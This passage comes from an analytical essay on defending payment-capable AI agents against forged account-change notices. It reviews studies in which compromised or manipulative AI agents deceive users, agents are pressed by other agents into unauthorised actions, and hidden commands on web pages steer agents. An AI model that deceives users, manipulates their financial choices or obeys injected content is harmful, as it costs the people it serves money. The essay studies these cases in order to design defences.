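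The researchers call the result for technical professionals the "expert's paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work but trust the process behind it without checking. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals in the disclaimer group noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. This is a reason not to assume that knowledgeable users will catch mistakes, but the evidence that experts do *worse* is thin. The interrupting alert was tested on only 21 professionals and 39 others, so the gap would have closed if one more professional had noticed the problem. The professionals' expertise was also in computing, which may not help or hinder someone checking a payment.

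Warnings helped most when they interrupted people and the output was easy to check. The alert raised the share of people who noticed the attack from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. For travel bookings, where participants would have had to compare prices elsewhere, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer remembered seeing it. But people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders and alerts, which they took as a sign of a careful system.

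In these tasks the agent deceives the user, so the results are most relevant to purchases like the $160 shoes, where the agent passes on a merchant's lie. They don't measure how many tenants would spot a forged letter. The researchers argue that people are more suspicious of unexpected messages than of an agent they have asked for help, which would make 8.6% too low for the letter. But someone who has accepted the letter has no reason to suspect an agent that does as it was told. The interrupting alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, and "send 1,100 to X" isn't suspicious when the user has asked to pay X.

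A person can also notice that something is wrong and still authorise the action. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) measured people's choices, which are closer to authorisation than noticing is. In a randomised trial with 233 participants, 62.3% of those who discussed a financial decision with a manipulative AI agent moved towards a harmful option, compared with 35.8% of those who talked to a neutral agent. The difference of 26.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the manipulation's effect than the 62.3%. An agent that used established psychological tactics was no more effective, at 59.6%. As in the other experiment, the AI was the deceiver, and participants chose between options but did not instruct an agent to carry one out.

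### Measuring the rent case directly

None of these figures counts people who read a forged document and then told an agent to act on it. The chance that a forged letter costs its reader money in this way is the product of two others:

P(loss) = P(request) × P(payment | request)

A loss requires two steps: the letter leads the tenant to ask for the payment, and the agent then makes it. The tests of agents described earlier estimate only the chance of the second step, because the researchers write the user's request themselves. Bank statistics record completed losses but not how many letters were sent to cause them.

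A suitable experiment would give participants a household to run, with a mailbox, a budget and an agent that can pay bills, and let them keep part of whatever money remained. Some would receive a genuine notice of a new account, some a forged one and some no notice. All of them could contact the landlord, at the cost of a few minutes. The researchers could then measure:

- **How many people ask the agent to pay the new account.** If 80% did so after both genuine and forged notices, they would simply be following notices. If 80% did so after genuine notices and 20% after forged ones, they would already be catching most forgeries.
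- **How they word the request.** Restated, pasted and delegating requests call for different defences, and benchmark tasks can't show which kind real users send.
- **What they do when the agent asks a question.** A plain "are you sure?" could be compared with "this isn't the account you paid last month".
- **Whether using an agent changes anything.** Another group would pay through an ordinary banking app, so that researchers could see whether people check less when an agent does the work.

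Such a study would need about 290 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 30%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most notices of new bank details are genuine, so in a realistic study a participant who handled ten of them should perhaps see one forgery at most, which gives the researchers a single useful observation per person. More forgeries would make the study cheaper, but participants would soon learn to expect them.

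## Checks that add what authorisation lacks

The agent can't tell from the tenant's request who owns account X, so a useful remedy must use other evidence or reduce the harm a mistake would do. The wording still matters because it determines whether the agent sees the landlord's letter.

### Checking who sent the letter

If landlords signed their letters digitally, an agent could check each signature with a public key the tenant received with the lease. A forger without the landlord's private key couldn't produce a letter that passed. A letting agency's online portal could serve the same purpose if the operator treated it as a trusted tool, as the witnessed-request gate allows.

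This check works best for delegating requests, because the agent opens the letter itself. When a tenant pastes the letter's text, the signature is usually lost because it covers the original file, so the agent would have to ask for that file. When a tenant restates the request, the agent receives only a number and would first have to ask where it came from.

Authentication fails if a criminal takes over the landlord's email account or portal login, which is how many invoice scams begin. The notice then comes from the right account, and has a valid signature too if the email software signs messages automatically. A genuine sender can also lie. For example, a letting agency that the landlord dismissed last week could send an authentic notice with its own account number.

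*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested how an agent responds to a misleading sender whose identity is genuine. The agent, running on the small open model Qwen3-4B, prepared a briefing while another agent pressed it to take steps the user hadn't approved, such as releasing the briefing. When the agent knew who the sender was, it requested an unauthorised action in 47.5% of 80 tests. When it could also see where the sender's claims came from, the rate rose to 76.25%. The rate fell to 15% when the agent was instead given the results of a trusted check on the evidence and told to check the evidence and its own permissions.

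One small model and two fictional tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions, and the last condition changed several things at once. But the results show that a proven identity may not stop an agent from being misled. The problem is smaller for rent, because a landlord normally knows which account is theirs, so an authentic notice from an honest landlord would settle which account is correct.

### Earlier payees and a telephone call

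Checking the tenant's payment history takes little effort and works for all three wordings, since the agent looks at the payment itself. If the tenant has paid another account for a year, the agent can see that X is new and save more laborious checks for the few payments like this one. The history doesn't help with the first payment to a new landlord, when any account would be new.

One such check is a callback, in which the tenant or the agent phones the landlord and asks whether X is right. The number should come from the lease or another record older than the letter, because a number in the letter might be the forger's. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* similarly advises hanging up on callers who claim to be from a bank, then using the organisation's public contact details. It doesn't estimate how much fraud this prevents.

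A callback defeats a forger who controls only the letter. It also works if the forger has broken into the landlord's email, as long as nobody replaces the call with an email. If the user restates the request as "pay 1,100 to account X", the agent must first work out whom to call, since the request doesn't mention a landlord. A callback fails if the landlord is lying.

### Payee-name checks

Banks can check whether the payee name a payer enters matches the name of the account holder, using Confirmation of Payee in the UK and Verification of Payee in the European Union. According to Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee*, the European check starts when the payer gives their bank a name and an account number, which the bank passes to the payee's bank. The payee's bank compares the name with its records, and the payer sees the result before sending the money. Banks in the eurozone have had to do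 this since 9 October 2025. The UK service can return a match, a near match, a mismatch or "unavailable". The Payments Association, an industry group, attributes "unavailable" results to causes such as timeouts and customers who have opted out.

The check targets almost exactly the fraud in the rent example. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes fraudsters who name a payee the victim knows but give their own account number. If the landlord is Jane Mason and X belongs to Carl Hope, the bank reports a mismatch when the agent enters "Jane Mason".

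But the forger can also choose the name. If the letter names the payee as "our new rent manager, Carl Hope" and the agent enters that name, the bank reports a match. With a pasted or delegating request, the agent may well copy both the name and the account details from the letter. With a restated request, it has to find a name somewhere, ideally in the lease. Always taking the name from a record older than the notice makes the check useful for all three wordings, although it produces a mismatch whenever a landlord really has handed rent collection to someone else. The agent must not respond to a mismatch by trying other names until one matches.

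Banks have adopted these checks widely. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, Confirmation of Payee covers more than 99% of Faster Payments, with over 2 million checks a day. Latvijas Banka processed 57.4 million European checks between October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

The effect of name checks on fraud is less clear. Vixio, a regulatory news service, reports that the UK regulator reviewed the first phase and concluded that the checks had reduced accidental misdirection and prevented an even larger rise in scams, but would not be enough alone. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, covers refunds and published fraud data but not name checks. In a Latvian survey, 68% of respondents had noticed the checks, and half of those said such services had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. That is about a third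 of all respondents, a large enough share that many of these transfers were probably typing errors rather than fraud.

France doesn't yet offer a clear comparison either. The Banque de France (2025) expected name checks to reduce fraudulent substitution of account numbers. The Banque de France (2026) later reported that fraud by manipulation rose 37% to €245 million in the first half of 2025, but the checks began only that October.

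The evidence about false alarms is better. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that 80% of 180 million French checks in the first month gave a match or partial match. The other 36 million or so gave neither, and only a tiny share of those could have been fraud. The volume of transfers hardly changed, which suggests most people who saw a warning corrected the name or paid anyway.

Foreign accounts are another weak point. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports that checks on cross-border payments still depend on systems built country by country.

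### Fact-checking what the agent reads

An agent could also investigate the letter's claims. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that false information can mislead an agent without any hidden command, and that agents should borrow methods from automated fact-checking. The agent would choose which claims to check, retrieve evidence, assess how reliable the source is, decide whether to believe the claim and explain its decision to the user. Choosing matters because every search takes time and money. In the rent case, the claim to check is that X belongs to the landlord, and a restated request depends on that claim without stating it.

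Schlichtkrull gave 19 models misleading documents in 60 scenarios, covering finance, healthcare, law, politics, charities and useless products. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for its user:

| What the model received | Average share of documents passed on | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 88.6% | 61.7–98.3% |
| The document and a sentence refuting it | 39% | 3.3–76.7% |
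| The document and a critical note about its source | 15% | 0–50% |
| The document, the refutation and the note | 5% | 0–31.7% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But larger models weren't consistently safer, and in several families the smaller ones were the least vulnerable.

Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and the notes, so the experiment measures how well models use good evidence they are given. An agent would have to find that evidence itself. The scenarios also included no genuine documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

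Schlichtkrull acknowledges that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60–65% of real claims, and that attackers can plant false evidence in the sources those systems search. Fraudsters who impersonate someone trustworthy are especially hard to catch by fact-checking. Schlichtkrull therefore recommends caution with agents that can make payments.

A web search would rarely establish who owns X, because private landlords don't publish their account numbers. It might expose a false story, such as a merger that never happened. But if the letter names a well-known agency as the new rent collector, confirming that the agency exists doesn't show that it owns X, so the agent still needs a name check or a telephone call. Fact-checking may be more useful for the running shoes described earlier, since the manufacturer's website could show whether the cheaper pair had been discontinued.

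### A confirmation built from the real action

Asking the user to confirm a payment doesn't help if the question misdescribes it. Suppose a web page has a button labelled "Save draft" that actually sends 5,000 to an attacker. An agent that relies on the label will ask whether to save a draft, and the user will agree.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, build the question from the action itself. Their system works in a browser controlled by an agent:

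1. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the form and extracts the type of action, the destination site, the recipient and the amount.
2. The code compares these details with the user's instruction. It raises the risk level if the user didn't mention the recipient or the amount, or asked only for information.
3. The browser displays the details in its own interface, where the web page can't change them. "Deny" is the default.
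4. If the user approves, the code reads the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser, and stops it if either has changed.

No language model writes any of the text on the card. In the example, the user would see a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger.

The researchers tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, using five models:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
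|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| A question based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A program, not a person, played the user and refused every action the card marked as high-risk. The zero therefore shows that the system flagged or stopped every attack that reached a submission, but not that a busy person would read the card and press "Deny".

The card does little for the deceived tenant. If the tenant types "pay 1,100 to account X", both details appear in the instruction, so the system classes the payment as low-risk and requires a single tap. Pasting in a letter that contains the account and the amount has the same effect. With a delegating request, the card shows a warning because the tenant hasn't typed the number, but it does so whether the letter is genuine or forged. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that the card can't help someone who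 has been tricked into giving the instruction.

A confirmation lets users compare the action with what they meant to order. The person who pressed "Save draft" sees a transfer and knows that something is wrong. But the tenant sees the payment to X that they meant to order. They are mistaken about who owns the account, which the confirmation doesn't show.

### Putting the missing facts in the question

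Suppose the agent adds, "This account comes from a notice received today and differs from the one you used before." This may be news to a tenant who only skimmed the letter and delegated the task, but not to one who typed or pasted the account number.

The sentence might still make the second tenant wonder whether the letter is genuine. In the earlier experiment with compromised agents, alerts that interrupted people helped most when the output was easy to check. That study didn't involve new payees, so it can't show how large the effect would be here.

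The agent also needs to know enough to write the sentence. If the letter came on paper and the tenant typed the number, the agent can tell from the payment history that the account is new, but it doesn't know about the notice.

Tenants would see the same sentence when a change of account is genuine, so they may learn to ignore it. A question that includes the result of an independent check would be more useful: "The bank says this account isn't in Jane Mason's name. Do you want to call her on the number in your lease before paying?" The deceived tenant then learns a fact that the forger was hiding and has an easy way to follow it up.

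### How often an agent would ask

People stop reading questions that appear too often. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, estimates how often one system, INTACT, would ask users a question. INTACT records which party's code created each element of a web page. It shows the model one element at a time, so text in one element can't direct the agent to act on another, and it asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

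On 1,091 real web pages, INTACT would have prompted for consent in 112 ordinary tasks, or about 10%. Of these, 58 involved tools that manage cookie and privacy choices, and 22 arose because INTACT misclassified a site's own secondary domain as a third party. The other 32, about 3% of all tasks, involved embedded services such as video players and calendars. Better domain identification and a saved cookie preference could therefore remove most of the prompts.

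To simulate a fully persuaded agent, Iqbal also inserted an attack into each page and told the model to obey it. A conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and each could at most lead to a request for the user's consent.

INTACT assumes that the website is honest and the user is trustworthy. If the tenant pays the rent through the bank's website, the payment form belongs to the bank, so INTACT wouldn't prompt the tenant about X, however the tenant worded the request. A rule for payments would have to prompt users about new payees instead. Most landlords seldom change accounts, so such a rule might interrupt tenants only once every few years.

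### Caps, delays and second approvers

Limits on payments work the same way for restated, pasted and delegating requests, because they don't depend on where the account number came from. An ordinary spending cap has to allow the full rent, but a lower cap could apply to the first payment to a new account. The agent might send 10 to X, then send the rest only after the landlord confirms receiving it. The confirmation has to come through contact details the tenant already had, because otherwise the forger could pose as the landlord and confirm the payment.

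A delay helps only if new evidence is likely to arrive before it ends. Holding the rent for a day achieves little if the landlord won't notice a missing payment until next week. Holding it until a few days after the due date would give the landlord time to complain, but it would also make genuine payments late.

Delays suit changes to account settings better, because these are rarely urgent. Febelfin, the Belgian banking federation, lists a waiting period before customers can raise their payment limits, along with messages telling them when a limit has gone up. If a pasted letter contained a hidden command to raise the tenant's limit, either measure would give the tenant a chance to notice.

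Bank transfers are hard to reverse once the recipient has moved the money, but a refund can limit the tenant's loss. The UK's refund rules cover up to £85,000 per claim, which Frontier Economics found is enough for more than 99% of eligible claims. After the rules took effect, the share of scam losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65% by value. The regulator's first-year figure is higher, at 88% of eligible claims, because it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible.

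The rules seem to have prevented some fraud as well as changing who bears its cost. The value of scams sent through Faster Payments was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the first year than in 2023. It fell most at the firms that had had the most fraud, as one would expect if the rules were responsible. But the evaluators couldn't control for other causes, and some fraud may have moved to payments the rules don't cover. They also confirm that timing explains the rise in UK Finance's figures, since those figures match their own once both use claim dates and leave out investment scams.

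A second approver adds protection only if they use different evidence or judgement. Suppose the tenant and a flatmate would each independently spot half of all forged letters. If both have to approve, a quarter of the forgeries get through. But if the flatmate accepts the tenant's word that the landlord has changed banks, half still get through. Asking the flatmate to phone the landlord would help more than asking for another signature.

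### Ten thousand account changes

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if forgeries are rare. Suppose agents receive 10,000 requests to change the account for a rent payment, and 20 of them follow a forged notice. A check that catches 90% of forgeries will flag 18 of those 20. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,980 requests, it will raise 499 false alarms. Only 18 of the 517 flagged requests, or about 3.5%, follow a forged notice.

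If agents refused every flagged payment, they would stop 18 thefts and 499 genuine payments. Telephoning the landlord about each one would be less disruptive. At ten minutes a call, 517 calls take about 86 hours, or just under five hours for each theft. If the rent is 1,100 and every call reveals the truth, the calls save 19,800, or about 38 per call. They are worth making if the time and trouble of each call is worth less than that.

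Reducing false alarms would make the alarms more accurate than catching the last few forgeries would. If the check caught all 20 forgeries without reducing false alarms, only 3.9% of its alarms would be right. If it caught 18 but flagged only 1% of genuine requests, about 15% of its alarms would be right. If it flagged a fifth of genuine requests, similar to the share of French name checks that produced no match, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

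### Protecting tenants without overruling them

The case for intervening is that the tenant wants to pay their landlord, and a pause that exposes the forgery helps them do it. Refunds also don't fully repair the harm, since Frontier Economics cites a survey in which 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects. Some victims resist help while they are still deceived, as the Philipps did when their bank blocked the third payment.

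But the agent usually doesn't know whether a tenant has been deceived. In the example above, 499 of the 517 people it stopped would have been right, and a refusal could make them late with the rent. Adults may also choose to take a risk, and having to justify a payment can mean revealing private matters to a company.

That company may have its own reasons for blocking a payment. UK firms have to refund most scam victims, so they may prefer to stop a payment that the customer would rather risk. Frontier Economics found that the extra checks mainly affected riskier payments and customers, including people who might be vulnerable. It found little sign of wider harm to customers, though the evidence was limited.

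These arguments support stronger responses as suspicion grows. When only 3.5% of alarms are right, a question or a phone call is reasonable because it takes an honest tenant a few minutes and leaves the decision with them, but a refusal is not reasonable. If the landlord, reached on a number from the lease, then says that X isn't theirs, the agent has good reason to hold the payment and tell the tenant.

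A few tenants will still want to pay. They might know something the agent doesn't, or the forger might be coaching them. For one month's rent, the tenant's decision should probably stand after a short delay. The case for a longer hold is stronger when someone is about to send their life savings, because they may never recover from the loss.

A tenant could avoid some of this conflict by setting a rule in advance, such as "never pay a new account until I've spoken to the landlord". The agent would then be following the tenant's own instruction when it held the payment. But a forged letter could persuade the tenant to cancel the rule, so any cancellation should take effect only after a few days, as increases in payment limits do at the Belgian banks.
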